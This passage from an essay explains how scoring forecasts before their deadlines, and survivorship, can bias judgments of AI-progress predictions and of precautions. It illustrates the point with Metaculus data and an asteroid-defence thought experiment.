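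Even these forecasts are easy to score unfairly. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) studies events that could happen at any time before a deadline. A question about such an event can be settled as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but as "no" only once the deadline has passed. Suppose 100 AI milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with arrivals spread evenly over that time. After two years, about ten will have arrived. Someone who looked only at the settled questions would find that every milestone had arrived, and would wrongly conclude that forecasts of 50% were far too low.

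Lehmann found this bias in data from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of 2,018 events with known outcomes, 35 had already happened, though their deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, or to ask forecasters for a separate probability for each year.

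If we count AI milestones before the forecasts' deadline, people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are. Waiting until the deadline corrects this bias. Counts of extinctions also make people who expected none look too accurate, but waiting can't correct that bias because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

In 2026 a former journalist who had dismissed worries about AI in 2015 wrote that the people he had disagreed with were right that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and that he now trusts their predictions much more. He singles out Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts at the end of 2024 for AI in 2025 were very accurate, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. This is a fair test because the period they forecast has ended. But he doesn't claim that the group was right about how dangerous AI is, and its members disagreed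 about that. Their record is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI's capabilities seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their estimates of how hard AI is to align.

### Why neglect looks successful

The same problem affects how people judge precautions. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares a civilization that invests heavily in finding and deflecting asteroids with one that does nothing. The first concludes that its strategy worked if it deflects an asteroid. The second concludes the same about its own strategy if no asteroid comes, but if one does, nobody survives to recognize the mistake.

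Suppose there are 1,000 prepared civilizations and 1,000 neglectful ones, and a deadly asteroid heads for 100 in each group. If the defences always work, all the prepared civilizations survive, and 100 of them have seen the danger for themselves. Among the neglectful ones, 900 survive, and none of those has ever faced an asteroid, so every one of them can say that doing nothing worked and saved money.

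The neglectful survivors are right to count their quiet past as weak evidence that asteroids are rare, but they mistakenly treat survival as proof that they chose well. A civilization choosing between the two strategies before the danger would have compared 1,000 survivors with 900 and asked whether the difference was worth the cost of the defences.
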